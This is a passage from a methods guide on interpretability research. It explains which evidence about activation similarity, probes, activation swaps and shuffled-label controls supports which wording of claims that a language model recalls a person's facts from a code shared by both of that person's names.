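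The choice of stranger can also create differences between people's curves. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that different ways of altering the comparison prompt can lead researchers to different circuits for the same model and task. Twain's curve with O. Henry as the recipient may therefore differ from George Eliot's partly because she has a different stranger. Each person should be tested with several strangers.

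### What the evidence allows researchers to write

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into three levels. An associational claim describes two things that occur together, as when a probe can read a person's identity from an activation. An interventional claim describes how changing one thing changes another. A counterfactual claim describes what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. They also put claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique at this third level. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

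That figure is approximate because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main judgments, and seven models agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. The guide for these judgments puts "encodes" at the highest level, but the paper's checklist for researchers uses "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, so naming the measurement is safer than relying on a verb.

The table gives wording for increasingly strong evidence about a group of people with two names. The layer numbers are examples.

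| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Similarity above matched strangers | "The names' activations are similar at layers 6 to 12, beyond what shared occupation, country and fame explain." |
| A person probe transfers to aliases | "A probe trained on main names can identify the person from the alias." |
| Whole-vector swaps, with a difference inside a limit set in advance | "Either name's activation is enough to make the model recall these facts in another person's prompt." |
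| Swapping a few directions, fitted on other people's main names, brings back the facts; removing them disrupts recall under both names | "Recall under both names depends on the same directions." |
| The same result before the facts appear in the activation, with few one-sided facts, and new facts taught under one name available under the other | "Facts are recalled from a common code at these layers." |

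The step from the third row to the fourth is the largest. A successful swap shows that an activation is sufficient to change the answer, but the model may have other ways of retrieving the same fact. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether an intervention can both restore a behaviour and damage it.

The fourth row also needs a control for the directions. Eftekharizadeh tested whether models' explanations of their answers drew on a misleading hint in the question. In one model, intervening on a direction fitted to the hint had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. To apply this control to names, a researcher would shuffle the person labels on the activations, refit the directions and repeat the swap. If the real directions recover 0.60 and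 the shuffled ones 0.40, only the remaining 0.20 is evidence about identity.

Even the last row rests on assumptions that no score can confirm. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching. The tested components must account for all the routes to the answer, the patch must not open a route that the model normally leaves unused, and the measured score must reflect the behaviour in question. None of the ten papers they examined had a section setting out such assumptions. They ask researchers to say how a conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For instance, if the swap opens an unused route, as in the network Grant and colleagues built, the result no longer supports a claim about a common code, only a claim about what the altered activation can make the model do.

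The wordings in the table don't specify how the alias reaches the common code, so each is compatible with the model following a link in earlier layers. They also don't state that the model can identify the two names as belonging to one man.

Negative results need the same care. By Eftekharizadeh's rule, a test that fails its control supports only the conclusion "not established" for the layer, position and strength tested. A researcher who finds no common code might write, "Swaps at the alias's last token, at layers 10 to 18, recovered less than 0.1 of the margin." Claiming that the model stores the facts twice would also require evidence of the second copy, such as training that changes the hometown the model gives for "Mark Twain" but not the one it gives for "Samuel Clemens".
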